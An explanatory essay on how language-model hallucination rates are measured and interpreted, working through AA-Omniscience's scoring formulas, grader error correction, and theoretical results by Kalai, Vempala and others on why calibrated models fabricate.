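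A claim-level error rate can't be converted into a response-level rate without knowing how the errors are distributed across answers. Differences in difficulty are enough to change the response-level rate, even if claims within each answer are independent. Suppose each answer contains 100 claims, and half the answers are about famous people, with 0.1% of claims false, and half are about obscure people, with 1.9% false. The average is 1%, but about 10% of the answers about famous people and 85% of those about obscure people would contain an error. That is 47% overall, compared with 63% if every claim had a 1% chance of being false. The share falls further if errors cluster more tightly. Among 100 such answers, 100 false claims could all be in ten answers, making 10% of answers flawed, or be spread one per answer, making all of them flawed.

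OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported error rates by claim and by response. The share of claims with an error was 65% lower for GPT-5 with extended reasoning than for its predecessor o3, and the share of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower. For GPT-5 without extended reasoning, the reductions compared with GPT-4o were 26% and 44%. Severity may explain part of the gap between the two measures, since the claim-level figure included minor errors and the response-level figure did not. A company could accurately report the same improvement as 26% or 44%, depending on which measure it chose.

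Some testers judge each document as a whole. In Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal tasks run by Artificial Analysis, a document that meets every grading criterion still gets no credit if it contains a single material hallucination. This suits work that a client will rely on, but it doesn't distinguish a document with one invented detail from a document with twenty.

### Documents and citations

The hallucination rate for summaries is usually the share that contain any content the source document does not support. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries by ten language models and had human experts label unsupported passages as unwanted, questionable or benign. Benign passages were those a reader would accept from general knowledge, such as the year 2016 in a summary about the London mayoral race. A model's rate can therefore depend on whether benign passages count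 as hallucinations.

For *FaithBench*, Bao and colleagues chose hard cases by keeping summaries on which popular automatic hallucination detectors disagreed. The share of hallucinated summaries in the benchmark therefore doesn't estimate how often models hallucinate in ordinary summaries. The benchmark is more useful for testing the detectors, the best of which were right only about half the time.

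*HalluHard* (2026) adds citations and follow-up questions. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The model has to give a source for its factual claims, and the conversation continues over several turns, with the model's earlier replies still in its input. An automatic judge then searches the web, opens the cited source (including the full text of PDFs) and checks whether it supports the claim. This can reveal that a source does not exist, or that a real source does not contain what the model attributes to it, which a reader would miss by only checking that the source exists.

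Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the strongest system in *HalluHard*'s results, still hallucinated in about 30% of the claims checked. The questions are deliberately hard and newer models have since replaced that one, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use in late 2026. It does show that a model with access to sources can still misreport them.

### AA-Omniscience

The hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis publishes come from a test of short questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and then revised them. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage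 in contract law, and the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about the capacity of a copper mine because it was too ambiguous to repair.

Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from several leading companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. They aimed for questions that only an expert in the field could answer. A rate on this test therefore describes how a model behaves on difficult questions, and they warn that their comparisons may not hold for easier ones.

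The models answer without web search or any other tool. They are instructed to give only the answer, and to make it clear if they do not know or need more context, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A model that guesses instead of abstaining is therefore going against its instructions.

A second language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. In one question, the tested model must give the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "28.0" is incorrect, and "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough. If the model responds that it isn't certain of the value without checking a table, the response counts as not attempted.

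Write *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not-attempted responses. Jackson and colleagues compute three scores from them:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer earns a point, an incorrect one loses a point, and a partial answer or an abstention earns nothing. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper, but none of them declined more than 58% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that declined every question would still score 0.

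The hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than answering partially or abstaining.

#### GPT-5.5 in April 2026

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the best on the test at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because they have different denominators. Applied to the full 6,000 questions, they work out as follows:

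- The model got 57% of 6,000 right, or 3,420, which leaves 2,580.
- It gave a wrong answer to 86% of those 2,580, or about 2,219.
- On the remaining 361 or so, it gave a partial answer or abstained.

So GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly. The index is 57 minus 37, or 20, which matches the published score. The share of attempts that were wrong can't be calculated exactly, because Artificial Analysis' article doesn't separate partial answers from abstentions. If all 361 of these were abstentions, the model attempted 5,639 questions and was wrong on 39% of them. If all were partial answers, it attempted every question and was wrong on 37%. In either case, reading "86%" as the share of GPT-5.5's answers that were false would overstate that share by more than a factor of two.

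The same relationship can be used to work backwards. Write *A* for accuracy and *H* for the hallucination rate, both as fractions. The share of all questions answered wrongly is *H*(1 − *A*), so

index / 100 = A − H(1 − A)

and therefore

A = (index / 100 + H) / (1 + H)

The original leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, gives the index for GPT-5.5's two main rivals. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives their hallucination rates to two decimals. Applying the formula to these figures gives each rival's accuracy and share of wrong answers to within about a percentage point.

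| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (of questions not answered correctly) | Wrong answers (of all questions) | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about 55% | 50% | about 22% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46% | 36% | about 20% | 26 |

GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but gave far more wrong answers, because it almost never abstained. Its hallucination rate was 2.4 times that of Claude Opus 4.7, but it gave only about 1.9 times as many wrong answers.

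The gap between the measures can be much wider. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at high reasoning had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lowest in the test. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 got 39 right and about 49 wrong, while Haiku got 16 right and about 22 wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, 56% of GPT-5's answers and 58% of Haiku's were wrong. Haiku was much better at declining questions it couldn't answer, but the answers it did give were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

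#### The scores in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public. It also corrected questions that were ambiguous or wrong and added new ones. The index is now called the net score. Most models score lower because the questions are harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

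On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, different models lead on accuracy, hallucination rate and net score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, hallucinating on 4% of the questions it does not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%.

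The formula above fills in much of the rest. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, so it answers roughly 22% of all questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 70%. Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and only about 5% wrong. Argon isn't among the top three on net score, so it scores no more than 46 and must get fewer than half of the questions right. A user who can look up whatever the model declines to answer might well prefer Argon or Carbon. Someone with no other source would get more correct answers from Fable 5.1, along with many more false ones and no way to tell them apart. (Even the basic figures can get mixed up on the way to the public. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, credits Carbon with a rate close to the one that the leaderboard gives for Argon.)

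### How the rate can rise without new errors

Suppose the developers of the earlier model, which got 40 questions right and 30 wrong and abstained on 30, train it further. It learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to abstain on, and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right / wrong / abstained | 40 / 30 / 30 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 30% | 30% |
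| Wrong, of attempts | 43% | 33% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 75% |
| Index | 10 | 30 |

The model gives the same 30 wrong answers as before, and a larger share of its answers are right. Yet its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis' formula rises from 50% to 75%, because the denominator has shrunk from 60 questions to 40. If the model had instead made the same gain in accuracy by learning the answers to 20 of the questions it used to get wrong, it would have 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 abstentions, and the rate would have fallen to 25%.

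Something close to this happened between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6% of the questions not answered correctly. By the formula, wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, a much smaller increase than readers might infer from the nine-point rise in the hallucination rate. The gain in correct answers offset the additional errors, so the index stayed level.

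Claude Opus 5 similarly scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, The Decoder reported. According to the article, the model also answered more often when it was uncertain, so the shrinking denominator is probably only part of the explanation.

Other changes in the rate reflect a real improvement. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Higher accuracy leaves fewer questions in the denominator, so the lower rate must also mean fewer wrong answers, in this case at least 44% fewer.

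There is a good case for publishing the rate despite these problems, because it isolates what a model does when it does not have the right answer, which accuracy conceals. Two models with 57% accuracy rank equally on an accuracy leaderboard even if one admits ignorance on the remaining 43% of questions and the other makes up answers. But the rate is most useful for comparing models of similar accuracy. For models that know very different amounts, or for successive versions of one model, the share of all questions answered wrongly is a safer guide to how much false content a user will see.

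The choice affects rankings. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall Intelligence Index, weighting accuracy at 10% and one minus the hallucination rate at 5%. The model in the table above would gain 2 points for its 20 new correct answers and lose 1.25 points because its hallucination rate rose, even though it made no new errors.

### The grader is a classifier too

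All these tests depend on a grader, which produces false alarms and misses like any other classifier. The checker that flagged 140 of 1,000 claims when only 50 were false would give a fabrication rate of 14%, almost three times the true 5%.

If the checker's error rates are known, its report can be corrected. In the notation of the precision formula (*b* for the base rate, *r* for the checker's recall, *f* for the share of true claims it wrongly flags), the share it reports is

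reported = r·b + f·(1 − b)

Solving for *b* gives

b = (reported − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, the correct rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *r* and *f*, which come from a sample that people have checked by hand. If *f* were really 8% in the example, the true rate would be 7.3%. If it were 12%, the true rate would be 2.6%. The problem gets worse as models improve. This checker would report 10% for a model that never fabricated anything. It would report 11.6% for a model with 2% false claims and 14% for one with 5%, so a model that fabricates two and a half times as much would look only slightly worse.

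Published figures on graders are hard to use in this formula because they rarely give *r* and *f* separately. Min and colleagues reported that their automatic version of FActScore had an error of less than 2%, measured as the difference between a model's automatic score and its score from human graders. False alarms and misses can cancel out in such an average, so the grader may still be wrong about many individual claims. Such errors matter little for ranking models, but they matter a great deal to someone deciding which sentences to delete.

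Wei, Yang and colleagues compared their search-based grader with human annotators on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found the grader right in 76. If that sample is typical, the grader was wrong and the humans right on at most 7% of all claims (24% of the 28%). Claims on which both made the same mistake would add an unknown number to the grader's errors. The grader OpenAI used for its GPT-5 figures agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims, and OpenAI's inspection of the disagreements suggested that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. Human labels are therefore an imperfect standard for measuring a grader's errors, at least when checking a claim takes a long search.

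Grading AA-Omniscience is easier because the grader has a reference answer and doesn't need to search for evidence. Jackson and colleagues picked a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later Gemini model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, citing its strong agreement with human judgment but giving no error rate. Most models' scores on the overall Intelligence Index moved by less than a point after that update, which also changed the graders of two other tests. This is reassuring about the rankings, but it doesn't show how often the grader mislabels an answer.

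Some of the distinctions in the 2025 paper's grading instructions are narrow. The instructions treat "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when it is 28. They list "1.5" as incorrect when the software version is 1.5.0, even though they describe it as correct but incomplete. A response that first admits ignorance and then suggests two possible names, one of them right, counts as not attempted.

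Small differences in labeling have a large effect on the hallucination rate because its denominator excludes correct answers. If a grader marks the answers to 1% of all questions as incorrect when they are partially correct, the rate rises by 2.3 points (1/43) for a model with 57% accuracy and by 3.1 points (1/32) for one with 68% accuracy. Errors in the answer key also matter more as accuracy rises, because a larger share of the answers marked wrong are actually right.

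## Why a calibrated model can still fabricate

A model can pick up falsehoods from its training text, but even a model trained only on true text can produce them. In a 2025 preprint, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang proved a minimum for how often a model generates errors, based on how badly the same model separates valid text from invalid text. This result matters most for base models, before any post-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the preprint in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

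### The is-it-valid problem

Imagine a world of 1,000 people in which the only texts are statements of the form "Ann Lee was born on 7 March". With 365 possible dates for each person, there are 365,000 plausible statements, of which 1,000 are true and 364,000 are false. The theorem uses these symbols:

- *V* is the set of valid texts and *E* is the set of errors. Their sizes, |V| and |E|, are 1,000 and 364,000 here.
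- *p*(x) is the probability of the text *x* in the distribution that the training text comes from. The theorem assumes that this distribution contains no errors, so p(E) = 0.
- *p̂*(x) is the probability that the model gives to *x*.
- err is the probability that a text sampled from the model is an error, or p̂(E).

The "is-it-valid" problem is a classification test. Half of its items are valid texts drawn from *p*, and the other half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely. Kalai and colleagues use the language model as a classifier without asking it anything. They take the probability p̂(x) and label the text valid if it is above 1/|E|, and an error if it is not. The share of items this classifier gets wrong is err_iiv, and the theorem says that

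err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, compares the model with the training distribution. Let *T* be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model produces such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution. (A second version of the theorem covers models that answer prompts. It replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of wrong ones.)

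Suppose the training distribution covers all 1,000 people equally, and the model has learned 800 of the birthdays. To generate a statement, it picks a person at random. If it has learned that person's birthday, it gives the right date. Otherwise, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each true statement about the 800 people then has a probability of 1/1,000. Each statement about the other 200 has a probability of 1/365,000, which is just below the threshold of 1/364,000.

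As a classifier, the model correctly rejects every false statement. It also rejects the true statements about the 200 people, so it is wrong on 20% of the true items and 10% of all items. As a generator, it writes about one of the 200 people 20% of the time and gets the date wrong in 364 out of 365 cases, so err is 19.9%. Texts above the threshold make up 80% of its output and 80% of the training distribution, so δ is 0. The theorem's minimum is

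2 × 10% − 1,000/364,000 − 0 = 19.7%

So a model that is right 90% of the time as a classifier is wrong about 20% of the time as a generator. The error rates differ by a factor of two because half the items in the classification test are false statements, which this model always rejects, and generation has no such easy items.

### How the proof works

The proof handles texts above and below the threshold separately. The classifier wrongly accepts every error above the threshold. Each of these errors has probability 1/(2|E|) of being drawn in the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. Errors above the threshold therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

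In the set *B* of all texts below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. The training distribution contains no errors, so the valid texts in *B* have a total probability of p(B) and make up p(B)/2 of the test. The remaining step is to show that the model generates errors from *B* with a probability of at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The model generates something from *B* with probability p̂(B), which differs from p(B) by exactly δ. *B* contains at most |V| valid texts, and the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. Everything else the model generates from *B* is an error, which completes the proof.

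In the example, statements about those 200 people make up 20% of the training distribution, so the model assigns 20% of its probability to statements it cannot tell apart. Nearly all of these statements are false.

### What δ measures, and why training keeps it small

The quantity δ is a weak measure of distribution calibration, the agreement between how often a model produces a group of texts and how often that group occurs in the training distribution. It compares these frequencies for only one group, the texts above the threshold, so even a model that has learned nothing can easily have a small δ. The table shows five models in the world of 1,000 people.

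| Model | Errors when generating | Errors on the is-it-valid test | δ | Minimum set by the theorem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows 800 birthdays and guesses the rest | 19.9% | 10% | 0 | 19.7% |
| Knows 800 and writes only about those people | 0% | 10% | 0.2 | None |
| Knows 800 and writes "I don't know" for the rest | 0% | 10% | 0.2 | None |
| Knows nothing and guesses every date | 99.7% | 50% | 0 | 99.7% |
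| Knows only the season of each birthday | 98.9% | 12.4% | 0 | 24.5% |

The two models that make no errors each have a δ of 0.2, which cancels out the rest of the bound. Training by next-word prediction steers a model away from both, because it reduces a loss equal to the average of −log p̂(x) over texts from the training distribution. Both models give zero probability to the true birthdays of 200 people, and −log(0) is infinite. A model could avoid the infinite loss by giving those 200 true statements some probability, but it cannot distinguish them from the false ones, so it has to give the false ones the same probability.

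Kalai and colleagues also give a more general argument. They take any model, multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a number *s*, and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At *s* = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to *s* is p̂(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a slightly different *s* would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

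For example, texts above the threshold might make up 90% of a model's output but only 80% of the training distribution. Setting *s* to 4/9 brings their share of the output down to 80% and lowers the average loss by about 0.04. The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, which is plausible for a large network.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because a calibrated model would abstain only about as often as the training text does. If half the texts about the 200 people were abstentions and half gave the true date, the model would abstain half the time and guess the other half, and about 10% of its output would still be false.

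### Poorly calibrated models with good confidence

The *Nature* paper remarks that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". The calibration it refers to is δ, so the remark is not an argument against honest confidence. The abstaining model in the table has a large δ because it writes "I don't know" in a fifth of its output, while the training text never does. Every date it gives is right, and it gives those dates with 100% confidence. If asked for the chance that one of the other 200 people was born on 7 March, it could answer 1/365, which would also be well calibrated. Its confidence is therefore reliable even though its output imitates the training text poorly.

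The model that guesses can have equally well-calibrated confidence. Dates it gives a probability of 1/365 are right one time in 365. But the reader sees only the sampled date. A fifth of the model's statements are still fabricated, even though both its distribution and its confidence are perfectly calibrated.

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) implies that a model that stops fabricating must depart from the distribution of its training text. The abstaining model does this with no loss in the quality of its confidence. So although the paper presents GPT-4's loss of calibration after post-training as a tradeoff for fewer hallucinations, the theorem does not require that tradeoff.

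### Facts that appear only once

The example assumed that the model was missing 20% of the birthdays. For real training text, Kalai and Vempala showed how to estimate the missing share by counting. They considered arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a model generates whole sentences like this one about Wilkins from the same probabilities, nearly all of them will be false.

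Their estimate uses a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. 100 celebrities appear eight times each, and 200 other people appear once each. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the person it describes appears nowhere in the other 999. By the same reasoning, the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of unseen facts is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of statements. Kalai and colleagues call this the singleton rate.

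The singleton rate in this training set is 20%, even though two thirds of the people (200 out of 300) appear only once, because the rate is a share of statements. The errors in this result are about people who never appeared in the training set. The model may have memorized all 200 singletons, which only show how common such unseen people are likely to be.

The result in the *Nature* paper covers prompts and abstentions, which Kalai and Vempala had left out. It assumes that the correct answer to each prompt is random and unrelated to the answers to other prompts. Write sr for the singleton rate (ignoring abstentions), *N* for the number of training examples, and |E_c| for the number of wrong answers to prompt *c*. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

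err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, 2/min|E_c| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The next term can be large unless there is a lot of training data. With a singleton rate of 20%, a δ of 0 and a million training examples, the bound is only 7.7%. With a billion examples, it is 18.9%, close to the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. This rule therefore applies to very large training sets.

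The bound cannot be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala had proved a similar result with a deliberately crude model that memorizes the facts it has seen, repeats them most of the time, and otherwise picks at random from everything it hasn't seen.

More training text might not lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections with a few very common items and many rare ones, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Adding the minutes of a town meeting, for example, may add facts that appear on no other page. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can turn a fact that appeared several times into a singleton.

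Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which fits the theory, since capitals appear many times in the training text. Invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations, fit it less well. The titles of books and articles usually appear several times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in library indexes, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the network may have too little capacity to store so many titles. If so, a database of titles would help even if it were built entirely from the training text.

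The is-it-valid theorem also covers errors caused by a poor model rather than missing facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it cannot distinguish the prompt that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. In a more recent example from the preprint, DeepSeek-V3, which processes text as tokens rather than letters, returned 2 or 3 in ten attempts at counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

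### Testing the singleton result

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Its simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it. The facts were film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and generated 10,000 of its own. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

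A hallucination rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% does not necessarily violate the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and the models' miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns used the bound to choose what to vary and did not try to check the inequality exactly. Their results support the direction of the relationship better than any particular number.

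They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to a few training examples. With the singleton rate held fixed, adding weight to 312 of the 5,000 training records (about 6%) halved the hallucination rate in some cases. A model trained this way fabricates less because it repeats itself more often, which moves it part of the way toward the model in the table that writes only about people it has learned about.

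Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small transformer language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies with seven details each, such as a birth date, a college and an employer. They measured two kinds of error. To test prompted recall, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthday is", and checked its most likely completion. To test free generation, they let it write biographies and calculated the share that contained falsehoods. They stress that neither measure can be worked out from the other, since a model can do well on recall and still hallucinate a lot when it writes freely.

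Miao and Kearns trained the small T5 model on data with a singleton rate of about 28%, and repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while the error rate on prompted recall stayed about the same. With ordinary training, recall continued to improve slowly but hallucination stayed higher, so choosing between the two versions by recall alone would have favored the one that fabricated more.

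Repeating examples was a less reliable remedy than that result suggests. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repeating them at the end of training made hallucination worse, and repeating them at the start reduced it by only 8% to 10%. All four models are small and old by current standards, the biographies were synthetic, and the paper's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala. The experiments are good evidence that singletons and calibration affect fabrication in a controlled setting, but they don't show how much of a modern chatbot's fabrication these two factors explain.

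The two meanings of calibration are easy to mix up, and Miao and Kearns do so when they introduce the idea. They say that a model is calibrated if a share *q* of the statements to which it gives probability *q* are factual. In the world of 1,000 people, the model gives a probability of 1/1,000 to each of the 800 statements it has learned. Their definition would require one in a thousand of these to be true, but all 800 are. Their formulas use the correct definition, which compares the probabilities with how often the statements occur in the training distribution.

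### How far the theorem reaches

The inequality holds for any language model, including a chatbot after post-training. But δ can be large for such a model, and then the theorem sets no useful minimum. This is why Kalai and colleagues say in the preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They argue that fabrication survives post-training because common benchmarks reward guessing.

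Even for base models, the theorem gives only a minimum rate of generation errors, and the true rate can be far higher. For each person, the last model in the table spreads its probability evenly over the season of their birth, treated as 91 dates. Each date has a probability above the threshold, so the classifier accepts all 91. It correctly classifies every true statement and roughly three quarters of the false ones, which makes it 87.6% accurate. When the model generates a birthday, it picks one of the 91 dates and is wrong 98.9% of the time, far above the theorem's minimum of 24.5%.

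If δ is small, a model with a high is-it-valid error rate must therefore fabricate often, but a model with a low one may still do so. The theorem also implies that a calibrated model that rarely generates errors must be good at the is-it-valid test. In this sense, generating valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it.

A model's error rate on a true/false quiz cannot be used as err_iiv in the formula, so a 90% score does not mean that err_iiv is 10%. The theorem's classifier compares the probability of a text with a fixed threshold, whereas a chatbot taking a quiz reads a question and generates an answer. The theorem also requires wrong statements to be drawn at random from all plausible errors, while a quiz writer picks a few that seem tempting. If every false date in the test fell in the right season, the season model would accept them all, and its accuracy would fall from 87.6% to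 50% without any change in what it generates.

Other assumptions make the theorem hard to apply to real text. It assumes that the set of plausible texts is finite and that every text is either valid or an error, and the singleton result also assumes only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues say an auditor could easily estimate δ by comparing training texts with the model's output, but this requires a value for |E|, and nobody can list all the plausible false biographies of a person.

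Most of these simplifications are reasonable in a proof that something goes wrong even under good conditions. Kalai and colleagues expect fabrication to increase when the training text contains errors or a fact can be worded in several ways. But Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that fabrication might be less likely when a document contains several related facts, or when facts that look arbitrary follow a pattern, such as people eating the same lunch every day. The theory also explains invented birthdays much better than unfaithful summaries, because Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to add unsupported details to a summary. A system could check the summary against the source and filter those details out.

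### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) takes a different theoretical approach and argues that no language model can be free of hallucination. It defines a "formal world" in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a computable function *f*. A model hallucinates if its output differs from *f*'s answer to any question. The proof uses diagonalization, a technique from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets.

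We can list all the models in some class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Let f(s) be the correct answer to question s. We can define f so that every model gets at least one question wrong by making f(s₀) differ from h₀'s answer to s₀, f(s₁) differ from h₁'s answer to s₁, and so on down the list. If f(sᵢ) instead differs from the answers that all the models from h₀ to hᵢ give to sᵢ, every model is wrong infinitely often. The model h₅, for example, is wrong on s₅ and every later question. More data or a better architecture doesn't help, because the improved model is already on the list.

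The proof is correct, but its conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. It shows that for any such list of models there is some possible truth on which they all fail, but not that they fail on the questions people ask in the actual world. A pocket calculator, for example, correctly answers sums nobody has typed into it before, and would be wrong only in a formal world where 3 + 8 is not 11.

Kalai and colleagues make a similar objection in the preprint. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it consists of a calculator and a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they limit their practical conclusion to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data. That concession is hard to reconcile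 with their definition, under which "I don't know" would count as a hallucination whenever it differs from *f*. Xu and colleagues also say that their main theorem does not apply to models that can consult outside knowledge, as many chatbots now do.

They are right that some tasks are out of reach. The number of strings of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet grows exponentially with *n*, so a model with limited running time cannot list them all when *n* is large. But failing to finish is different from fabricating, because the model could say that the list is too long, which would be true and useful.

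Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a slightly stronger version of the theorem but question its practical importance. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer, if users rarely ask those questions. Suppose users ask the first question on an infinite list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. If a model is wrong on every question from the 21st onward, users will get a wrong answer about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, given enough good data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

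The amount of data needed may be enormous, since Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of language or truth that would let a model generalize from one question to another. The singleton result suggests why the data might never be enough for some kinds of fact. If rare facts remain a constant share of the text as more is collected, there will always be people whose birthdays the model has not seen. This is a reason to expect gaps in a model's knowledge, but a model can respond to a gap by abstaining. Although their title includes the word "must", Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable.

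### Avoiding errors and covering the truth

Abstaining avoids errors but reduces coverage. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) ask whether a generator can combine validity, which they call consistency, with breadth. A generator is consistent if, given enough examples, it stops producing invalid text. It has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid text that was not in its training data.

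In their setup, the set of valid texts is one of an infinite list of candidates, and the generator sees only valid examples. A simple case uses whole numbers instead of texts. The valid set is either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some lowest value upward. Suppose the examples so far include 12, −3 and −57, and nothing lower than −57. A generator that stays above the lowest example it has seen will always be right. But if every whole number is valid, it will always miss the numbers below that example, however many examples it sees. A generator that goes below −57 can cover them, but its output will be invalid if −57 is the lowest valid number. Valid examples alone can never rule out either possibility.

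The general result builds on work from the 1960s and 1970s about learning a language from examples. Computer scientists had shown that for most interesting lists of candidate languages, no method can reliably work out which one the examples come from. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a generator can still always learn to produce new valid texts, if it doesn't have to cover all of them. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that a generator with both consistency and breadth could be used to identify the right language, so for most lists no such generator can exist. Their proof covers any system that produces text one token at a time, and later work extended the impossibility to other generators.

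Unlike the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, this result doesn't assume calibration. It is also less directly about real models, because it concerns what happens as the number of examples grows without limit and requires complete coverage, which a chatbot doesn't need. Ordinary language models usually give every possible string some tiny probability, so they technically have full breadth and a nonzero chance of error, but the size of that chance is what matters to users.

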